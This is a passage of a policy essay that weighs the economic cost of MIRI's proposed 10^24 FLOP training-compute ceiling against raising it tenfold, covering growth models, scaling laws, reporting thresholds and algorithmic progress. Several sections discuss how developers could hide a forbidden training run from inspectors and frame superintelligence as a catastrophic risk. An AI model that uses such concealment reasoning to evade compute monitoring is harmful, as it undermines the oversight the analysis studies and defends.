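Both sides of the dispute about a ceiling can use this table. Once AI drafts ten times as much as people did, a far better drafting model adds at most another 10 per cent to output. If larger models would mainly get better at what existing models already do well, a ceiling would cost very little. But if a larger model can also help with the checking, it could add much more, because doubling the amount of checking doubles output, as the last row shows. So the value of a larger model depends on whether it removes a weak link.

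Jones and Tonetti give a general version. If AI does an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share s of GDP, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so at that value unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, their preferred σ of 0.3 gives a gain of about 19 per cent (they print 18).

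These results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 50 per cent; if it is 0.75, GDP more than triples. Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for a low value. Estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model σ should be lower than that. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computers had spread everywhere. The share should fall in this way when a task becomes abundant and other tasks limit output.

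The 19 per cent figure also excludes whatever people freed from cognitive work would add by moving into other jobs, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed.

Growth can be fast even in models with complementary tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Part of the disagreement is probably about how quickly the gains arrive. A one-off gain of 19 per cent adds less than a percentage point to annual growth if it is spread over 20 years, but 19 points if it arrives in one year. In GATE, the economy puts a fifth of world output into AI at once, so the gains come quickly.

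Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with workers moving between tasks and automation speeding up research. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. In a faster case, where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026 give a newer growth figure of 13 per cent for this case. However, the fast case starts with growth above 4 per cent, about twice the actual US average, so it includes an acceleration that has not yet appeared in GDP.

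Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this case is too slow, because automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. If that is right, weak links would still delay growth, but by years instead of decades. Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, though the company made contact only after the article on weak links was in proof.

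### An explosion in capabilities without one in growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They nevertheless consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

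They start by asking how much richer people could be in 15 years, because growth rates are hard to picture. An economy doubles in 15 years if it grows by 4.7 per cent a year, and becomes ten times as large if it grows by 16.6 per cent a year. At the higher rate, it is a hundred times as large after 30 years. Predictions of double-digit growth are therefore very strong claims about how people will soon live.

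Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory if machines can replace workers. But this leads to double-digit growth in practice only if several conditions all hold:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If they spend more on things that still need a person or a scarce physical input, growth depends on those.
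- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value.
- AI has to automate research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

All five are much less likely to hold together than any one is to hold alone. If, for illustration, each had a 60 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8 per cent. But some of them probably go together, since AI that could automate research could also automate a lot of other work, so the true figure might be considerably higher.

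Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth in real GDP per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet shows they are sincere, but they could win even if growth reached 12 per cent, so a win would not confirm the baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

Moll and Imas give good reasons to discount the most extreme estimates of what a ceiling would forgo, but a ceiling could still be expensive under their baseline. An economy that grows by 4.5 per cent a year is 27 per cent larger after ten years than one that grows by 2 per cent. If a ceiling removed one of those extra 2.5 percentage points of annual growth, the economy would be 9 per cent smaller after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The ceiling would be cheap only if most of the extra growth came from models that people could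 still use or build.

### Where the forecasts part ways

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, compares forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade. Anton Shenk, who works on AI policy at RAND, traces the difference to three assumptions. (The article calls the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent and a scenario of Korinek's with 18 per cent growth "25-fold", but the first figure covers ten years and the second covers one. In the same units the gap is about 250-fold.)

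One assumption is about which jobs AI can do. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, where anyone can tell whether the result is right, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context and is difficult to judge. In his view, AI can learn the hard tasks only by imitating people, so it won't do them much better than the average person. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI climbs as developers add compute and data. Of the assumptions, this one most affects what a ceiling would cost. If Acemoglu is right, larger training runs would not let AI do much more of the economy's work, so a ceiling would cost little, but if Korinek is right, AI needs those runs to do the work where most of the value is.

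Forecasters also disagree about how quickly the economy can absorb what AI can do. The OECD's economists emphasise obstacles such as regulation, licensing, liability and inertia, especially in health care. Goldman Sachs expects profits to overcome such obstacles and projects that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Aghion and Bunel describe early factories in which one central shaft drove all the machines, which had to stand in rows beside it. Electric power did little for productivity until around the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run by itself and owners could rearrange their factories. If offices and hospitals need ten years to reorganise around existing models, they would lose little in that time by not having larger ones. The argument is weaker if a more capable model needs less reorganisation,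 just as a new employee needs less than a new machine. Shenk notes that AI might also speed up its own adoption by handling compliance and regulatory paperwork.

The remaining assumption is whether AI can automate innovation, and so whether it can keep raising growth or will only make people richer once.

Shenk proposes ways to test each assumption. Wage gaps between occupations should narrow if AI is mastering hard tasks. Adoption should spread into regulated sectors if institutions aren't limiting it. Research output should start to rise with spending on compute instead of the number of researchers. In May 2026 Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", since wage gaps weren't narrowing and US patents per researcher showed no clear change. These indicators respond slowly, so they are better evidence about 2025 than about 2035.

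### New products, research and the longer run

The task-based formula does not count gains from new products or faster research. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the automation of ideas and may therefore be a lower bound. The omission is serious because these gains may last longer than the ones the formula counts. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. An invention that improves research can raise growth for much longer, and Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

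Defenders of the low estimates can reply that research has weak links too. AI can suggest millions of new materials, but as Aghion and Bunel point out, someone still has to test them. This is a fairly good reply for a ten-year forecast, since a discovery made in the eighth year will have had little effect on the economy by the tenth. But it shows only that most of the discoveries' value would come later, not that they would be unimportant.

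Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, emphasises that electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without lifting US growth above its long-run average. This history seems to support the low estimates too, but it does not show that a country could have done without any of these technologies at little cost. Jones suggests that growth would have slowed if new technologies had not kept arriving, because ideas in any one field get harder to find. By that reasoning, AI might leave growth at 2 per cent and still be worth a great deal, because without it growth might fall to 1.5 per cent. A ceiling's cost would then appear in the statistics only as a gradual slowdown, which people could blame on something else.

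The ten-year horizon is the weakest part of the case. Jones and Tonetti estimated how US business TFP would have grown if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, with TFP rising by about 12 per cent instead of about 140 per cent. The estimate is rough, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when, and the share falls to 57 per cent with a σ of 0.1. A training-compute ceiling also wouldn't freeze automation so completely, because developers would find better methods and engineers would go on improving other machines. But most of the long-run gain in their account comes from moving machines into new tasks, which a ceiling might slow.

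Supporters can answer that a ceiling need not last for thirty years. If faster automation will raise incomes in 2060 by only 13 per cent, a ceiling that delays the whole process by five years would remove only what automation would have added in the five years before 2060, perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of income. Jones also warns that the harms from powerful AI could arrive sooner than the benefits, which would make an early delay more worthwhile than a late one. All of this depends on governments lifting the ceiling once it has served its purpose, and they may see little reason to review a limit that costs little in any one year.

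## The case for raising the ceiling tenfold

When a government reviews its ceiling, developers will probably ask for a higher one. MIRI, which proposes 10^24 FLOP, calls its thresholds a best guess. It says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that too low a limit would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Supporters of raising the ceiling to 10^25 think a limit of 10^24 would do this.

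### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its training compute:

Loss = k × C^(−0.05)

In the formula loss = kC^(−0.05), C is training compute and k is a constant. Under this formula, ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), which lowers it by about 11 per cent. A thousandfold increase, roughly the gap between 10^24 and the leading models, lowers it by 29 per cent. The first tenfold step delivers more than a third of that improvement, because each later step takes 11 per cent off a smaller number.

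It is hard to tell from this how much more useful the model becomes. Loss depends on the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next. If the loss is 2.0, that probability is typically about 14 per cent (e^−2.0), and cutting the loss by 11 per cent raises it to 17 per cent. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over 100 words this gain makes the actual passage nearly three billion times as likely. Neither number shows whether the model can prepare a tax return. MIRI regards loss as meaningless in itself. To link loss to usefulness, researchers would have to show that it tracks scores on some test, and then that the test resembles real work, which is notoriously difficult.

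CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example closer to real work. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written computer programs from about 65 to about 75 per cent. On the same trend, $1 billion would raise it to only 80 per cent and $1 trillion to 90. The value of these gains depends on the job. If a project needs all five of its programs to work, and failures are independent, the tenfold increase in budget doubles its chance of success from about 12 to about 24 per cent.

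CSET adds that people had already beaten those pass rates by using existing models more inventively, which they could also do under a ceiling. The figures come from an older generation of models. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that each tenfold rise adds a constant share of tasks. So neither source measures what going from 10^24 to 10^25 would add with current methods.

The benefit also depends on which models people can already use. A company that can keep using an existing 10^27 model has little use for a new 10^25 model, which will usually be weaker. New models would be most valuable where the old ones do badly, perhaps in a language with few speakers or with specialised scientific data. They would become more valuable over the years as the old models' knowledge went out of date. Raising the separate limit on post-training tenfold, from 10^23 to 10^24, would let developers improve the most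 capable existing models, so it might be both more valuable and more dangerous than raising the limit on new runs.

MIRI's restrictions on research make extra compute more valuable. Monitors would probably allow only training algorithms that predate the agreement, so new models could improve mainly by using more compute. Under a ceiling without such restrictions, developers could get much of the same gain by waiting for better methods.

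### Developers far from the frontier

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect many developers far from the frontier. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could raise. The table scales MIRI's figures for 10^24 up and down, and its last column is based on Lee's estimate for the largest data centre of late 2025.

| Training run | Cost | Time on 16 H100 chips | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time in the largest data centre |
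|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 7 days | 1 or 2 | 1 minute |
| 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 | 10 weeks | 13 | 11 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 2 years | 130 | under 2 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 20 years | 1,300 | 18 hours |

The European Commission, using a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, puts the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. Such estimates are rough, but far more organisations can afford a 10^25 run than one at the frontier.

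A ceiling of 10^24 would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, while one of 10^25 would have allowed it. Anyone can download both models, and MIRI does not believe that even frontier models are dangerous yet in the relevant sense. Regulators would struggle to explain to a developer why training a model is too dangerous when the public already has a better one. MIRI answers that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the limit should leave a wide margin, particularly as methods improve. MIRI can also point out that most small developers adapt existing models rather than train large ones from scratch, and the agreement would let them use about $100,000 of compute on each.

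The ceiling would also affect competition. It would apply to every company, so a firm with $1 million could train a new model with as much compute as any rival could. But companies that trained models with 10^27 FLOP before the ceiling could keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally use that much compute. A permanent ceiling would therefore protect those companies from new rivals until the old models lost their value. Raising it tenfold would cut their advantage in compute from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, which would help newcomers but leave them far behind.

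Compliance costs are a separate burden. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports interviews with companies about the EU's AI Act. One interviewee thought a start-up has to employ a regulatory officer from its first day, and others had noticed customers moving to large suppliers because the customers assumed those suppliers complied. Civil society groups replied that it was too early to know how the Act would work in practice, and one asked who the threatened innovation was meant to benefit. The companies have an interest in lighter rules, and the interviews were not about compute thresholds. But their basic point is sound, because a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost.

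Raising MIRI's ceiling would not reduce this burden, because the declarations and monitoring would still start at 10^22 FLOP, where a run costs about $10,000. A university group that trains a model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP would face the same procedure whether the ban began at 10^24 or 10^25. Someone mainly worried about paperwork for small developers should ask for a higher monitoring threshold or quicker approvals.

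### Detecting a forbidden run

A higher ceiling may be easier to enforce, because the runs it forbids are larger. MIRI's agreement would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. On 16 H100s, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 20 years. To finish within 90 days, a developer would need about 130 chips for the smaller run and 1,300 for the larger, and 1,300 chips are much harder to buy, power and conceal.

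These times are probably too short. They imply that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly its rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, but real training runs usually achieve half of that or less. Lower-precision arithmetic would make up for some of the difference.

MIRI accepts that ease of monitoring favours higher thresholds but gives it little weight. It even doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips. But raising the ceiling wouldn't help anyone find a hidden cluster of 130 chips. It would make that cluster's 90-day run legal, which is no safer if the resulting model is dangerous.

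If inspectors can't detect violations of a low limit, honest developers will obey it while others break it, and governments that suspect each other of cheating may abandon the agreement. A limit of 10^25 that everyone observes could therefore be safer than a limit of 10^24 that some developers ignore. This is a good argument for 10^25 only if training runs between the two limits are unlikely to produce a catastrophic model.

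The argument also applies only to developers who have to assemble a cluster in secret. The largest data centres could finish a forbidden run of either size within a day, and MIRI's agreement would let them stay open to run existing models. Counting chips would not reveal such a run, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Hiding 18 hours of training would be only a little harder than hiding two.

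### The disputes over reporting thresholds

The current political disputes are about reporting thresholds, not ceilings, but they are still useful evidence of what developers and governments object to.

In the EU, the dispute is over the 10^25 threshold for "systemic risk". *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that France asked for a review in January 2025 and wanted the threshold and the other criteria updated by 2 August, when the duties began to apply. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

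Neither government is reported to have proposed a specific number. In October 2025, Germany sent the Commission a list of changes it wanted, and according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, it asked for criteria that go beyond computing power. This differs from a tenfold rise, because a model above 10^25 could escape the extra duties if it did badly on the other criteria, and a model below 10^25 could still be subject to those duties.

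The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In October 2025, its research centre published a study on compute thresholds that proposes reviewing and adjusting them regularly (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). But the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The rules became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*), and there is no sign that the Commission has moved the threshold since.

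The US dispute is about lowering a threshold. Laws and bills there had commonly used 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25 in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta above both lines. Their duties would include:

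- testing models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and publishing a summary of the results
- a public risk report at least every six months
- access for at least one independent evaluator
- a report to the government within 15 days of discovering a serious incident

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised the 10^25 threshold twice. In October 2026, he objected to a bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's head Dario Amodei had called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that 10^25 is a hundredth of what the leading models use. According to EconoTimes's summary of his case, smaller firms would have to pay for safeguards designed for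 much more advanced systems, and richer laboratories could absorb the expense more easily.

The arithmetic partly supports Sacks. If the duties cost a firm $2 million, they would add 20 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 run and 0.2 per cent to that of a 10^27 run, at MIRI's price per FLOP. But a firm below Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would pay nothing, however large its model. Sacks's objection therefore depends on whether the bill keeps those thresholds from the June framework. If it does, very few start-ups would be affected soon. He has a stronger case about what happens "eventually", because a 10^25 run gets cheaper every year and some start-ups will grow past $500 million.

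The GAAIA, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, also uses revenue thresholds to protect small developers. A company counts as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million in the previous year, and as a large one only if it was above $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### Which arguments apply to a ban

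Sacks's complaint about fixed costs mostly does not apply to a ban, because a developer doesn't have to write reports about a forbidden run. The cost is the lost value of the model. For a small firm that wants to train at 5 × 10^24, this could be much worse than paperwork, because no amount of money or effort would make the run legal. The general complaint that rules aimed at the frontier should not reach people far below it is therefore stronger against a ban at 10^24 than against a reporting threshold at 10^25.

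Exempting small firms, the usual remedy, would not work here, though. Lawmakers can excuse a small company from reporting because it probably has few users and little money for lawyers, but they can't sensibly excuse it from a ban on dangerous training runs. A model is no less dangerous because its owner has low sales, and a large company could set up a small one to do the training. Bengio's rebuttal mechanism has a similar problem. A developer who has trained a model can present test results to show that it is harmless, but a developer asking to start a forbidden run has no model to test.

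European governments' wish to help local firms does apply here, because a ceiling would hurt a French company more than the American rivals it trails, for the reasons given above about existing models. The criticism that FLOP is a crude measure also applies. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. If so, a ban at 10^24 would stop some harmless models, but a ban at 10^25 would let through more dangerous ones, so the criticism isn't a reason to prefer either number.

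A higher ceiling might be safer if it borrowed a feature of European law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. A treaty could similarly set the general ceiling at 10^25 and let inspectors stop particular runs below it. MIRI's governing body would already have that power between 10^22 and 10^24, so extending it to 10^25 would be a fairly small change. Most developers would get the extra compute, but officials would have more discretion and developers would be less certain which runs they could start.

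### Exemptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles

Governments could also keep the ceiling at 10^24 and grant exemptions, which MIRI's agreement allows, where the benefits seem largest. An exemption for medicine would answer the strongest moral objection to a ceiling, that it delays treatments, without giving every developer ten times the compute.

The EU has been having a similar argument about duties under the AI Act. Bertelsmann Stiftung suggests regulating AI in medical devices through existing medical device law, which requires clinical evaluation and proof that benefits exceed risks. In the 2026 negotiations, the centre-right in the European Parliament, with German support, wanted to let makers of machinery and medical devices follow their own sector's rules instead of the Act. Several member states and the centre-left opposed this, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue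 Breakdown*. A more limited text from the Council of the EU (2026) would let the Commission relax particular duties where the sector's law already gives equivalent protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

That test is sensible, but medical law would often fail it if the worry is catastrophe. A medical device regulator checks whether a product is safe for patients, not whether a model trained to design drugs could also help someone design a pathogen, or whether its owner could later train it for another purpose. An exemption for medicine would need its own checks on the training data, who can obtain the model and what they do with it. Self-driving vehicles are an easier case, since a model trained only on driving data is unlikely to learn much about biology or hacking.

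Many useful medical models are also general ones. A doctor who wants a better assistant for reading papers and explaining test results needs a model that is good with language, which would also make it good at many other things. If the exemption covered such a model, any developer with a hospital among its customers could ask for the same treatment. Excluding it would deny patients some of the benefit that the exemption was supposed to protect.

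Exemptions are better than a general rise for narrow systems whose developers can describe the task and the data in advance. They would do little for uses that nobody has thought of yet, and each exemption would need a two-thirds vote under *Article IV*. A general rise to 10^25 would automatically allow those unforeseen uses, but it would also allow dangerous ones.

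## The case against raising the ceiling

MIRI's main argument for a low limit is that people know so little. It doesn't claim that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous.

The ceiling is meant to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't add much catastrophic risk, so in principle it belongs just below the point where the danger starts. But nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't help much, because they forecast a model's loss and assume that methods and data stay the same. The frontier also seems to be approaching some of the capabilities that worry MIRI. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares this to driving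 through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The driver should brake, so the limit should be well below the frontier.

MIRI accepts the risk of leaving a huge amount of value unused because it thinks setting the ceiling too high would be much worse. It calls the 10^24 FLOP ceiling a gamble that this much compute, used with methods and data that predate the agreement, is not enough to train a superintelligence. It is also gambling that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks, won't be enough even with whatever researchers discover illegally afterwards.

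Part of the gap between the ceiling and the frontier is a buffer, because the agreement would take perhaps one or two years to come into force and models of any given size would improve in the meantime.

### A fixed ceiling rises by itself

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP can do what would take this much compute with today's methods:

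Effective compute = C × r^t

Effective compute gradually rises even under a fixed ceiling. If r is 3, it is ten times as large after 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). A government that kept its ceiling at 10^24 instead of raising it to 10^25 would therefore have models equivalent to today's 10^25 models by early 2029.

The last two columns of the table give the time until a training run at the ceiling could match today's leading models, which are assumed to have used 10^27 FLOP. That time depends heavily on the rate.

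| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold gain | Ceiling of 10^24 matches today's frontier | Ceiling of 10^25 matches today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

In every row, raising the ceiling tenfold uses up a third of the time. Supporters of a rise can point out that this is only months at the faster rates, but opponents can answer that the total time is then so short that even months are hard to give up.

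The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold a year from one method, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold from models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates roughly tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold, but presents this as a loosely held guess.

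These rates may be too high for a world with a ceiling, because developers achieved them while their training runs were growing. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more at larger scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. In an example Epoch AI takes from the paper, a modern transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If nobody may train larger models, gains of this kind stop growing. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress came from better data, which developers could keep improving under a ceiling.

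Developers can get better data through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. MIRI's agreement would leave the old frontier models in use, so developers under the ceiling would have excellent teachers. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the teacher's level but doesn't by itself take a model past it. The fastest rates in the table therefore probably apply to catching up with existing models, and progress may slow as capped models approach the old frontier. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who thinks the danger lies beyond that frontier.

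### Why the ceiling comes with limits on research

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which is why MIRI's agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and say it is normally a bad idea, but they give several reasons for including it.

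The first is the steady improvement in methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same control over capabilities. The agreement's threshold of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single chip would exceed it. Eventually inspectors would have to check home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, which give less warning. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a different way to build AI that needs far less compute.

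The agreement would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small clusters, and more efficient AI chips. It would still allow work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. Inspectors would check that any training run above 10^22 FLOP used only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. In MIRI's *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits of this kind. But he warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, and that AI able to do the research itself would make limits on human researchers far less effective.

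If these limits work perfectly, training with 10^24 FLOP will produce the same capability in 2036 as it does now, so opponents of raising the ceiling can't tell developers to wait for better methods instead. If the limits fail, models trained under the same ceiling will become more capable, and governments may have to lower it to hold capability at the same level.

### Mistakes that governments can and can't correct

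The main argument against raising the ceiling is that a ceiling set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Governments can raise a low ceiling next year, and the chips will still be there. But if a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model under a higher ceiling, lowering it afterwards does not remove the model.

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model across chips and save it repeatedly. Even a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a suspicious rival. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use AI, even on small clusters, which is much harder than watching for large training runs.

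He also rates the creation or release of a dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible for governments to reverse, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and lobbying by AI companies as reversible. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he recommends acting early.

However, a ceiling that is too low may not be so easy to correct. In the version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the executive council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a change. The head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, for 30 days, if inaction would pose a security risk. This emergency procedure would help to lower the ceiling but hardly to raise it. The ceiling also prevents the training runs that would show the benefits of a higher limit. It could therefore last for decades without anyone being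 able to prove it was too low.

Some losses would be permanent even if governments raised the ceiling promptly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy when

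(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This is only a statement about life expectancy, and it counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations. When his model allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

His argument works much better against a permanent ban on superintelligence than in favour of a limit of 10^25. A 10^25 run that can't produce superintelligence won't prevent most of those deaths, and one that can is the kind of run the ceiling exists to stop. That leaves the ordinary medical progress that somewhat better models might bring. If, for illustration, raising the ceiling cut deaths by 0.1 per cent, it would save 62,000 lives a year, and each year's delay would lose that many lives for good.

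So the forgone value isn't fully recoverable, and opponents of a rise should admit this. They can still argue that the loss is limited, unlike the loss from human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the higher ceiling in this example would, on average, kill more people than it saved if it added more than about a 1 in 130,000 risk of extinction each year. But nobody can rule out a risk that small at 10^24 or 10^23 either.

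### How low is low enough?

If not knowing what level of training compute is dangerous is a reason to prefer a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^25, it is equally a reason to prefer 10^23 to 10^24. Taken literally, this argument would require stopping training altogether.

MIRI gives reasons for not monitoring training below 10^22 FLOP. Hobbyists should not break the rules by accident, for instance, and the rules should not interfere with computing unrelated to AI. According to Scher and colleagues, models trained with 10^22 FLOP have also appeared innocuous so far. These are good reasons for the monitoring threshold, but they don't explain why the ban should start at 10^24 instead of 10^23 or 10^25.

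Existing models could provide a better rule. As recently as August 2026, Barnett treated them as not catastrophically dangerous, so we know least about runs larger than today's 10^27 FLOP. The best argument against a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP is that people already use models that are probably stronger than a new 10^25 FLOP model would be. Opponents of raising the ceiling can't answer that argument just by repeating that nobody knows where the danger starts.

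They can answer that the ceiling needs a margin below the largest run that seems harmless. The margin has to cover several things that could go wrong:

- Researchers may secretly find better methods before inspectors notice.
- Tests may have missed dangerous capabilities in existing models.
- Developers may learn to get much more out of a model through post-training or extra computation when it answers.

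If the right factor for each of these is ten, the margin is 1,000 and the ceiling should be 10^24. If it is three, the margin is 27 and even 10^25 is lower than necessary. I made these factors up for illustration, and no one has measured them.

But researchers could try to measure them, and a dispute over a margin is easier to settle than one over a threshold that nobody can locate.

### The jump when a ceiling ends

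Another objection to a low ceiling is that AI could advance suddenly when it ended. While it was in force, companies would keep building data centres to run existing models, and some researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers could then use all of this at once. The advance could be large even without new chips. At the speed Lee estimated for the largest data centre of late 2025, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 75 days, so a developer could go from the ceiling to today's frontier in under three months. Safety researchers would have very little time to study the models in between. A ceiling might even speed up the search for efficient methods, since developers could no longer rely on larger runs, and some of those methods might also work at a larger scale.

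The catch-up would probably be incomplete, because developers learn from each large run how to do the next one. Epoch AI suggests that some techniques, such as training models to reason, would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers who had spent ten years below 10^24 would lack experience with large runs. The limits on research would also leave them with fewer new methods and less efficient chips.

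The chips themselves are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues considered destroying them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss of existing AI services. Plan A, a 2026 proposal, has a narrower remedy. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power its rival had added since making it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

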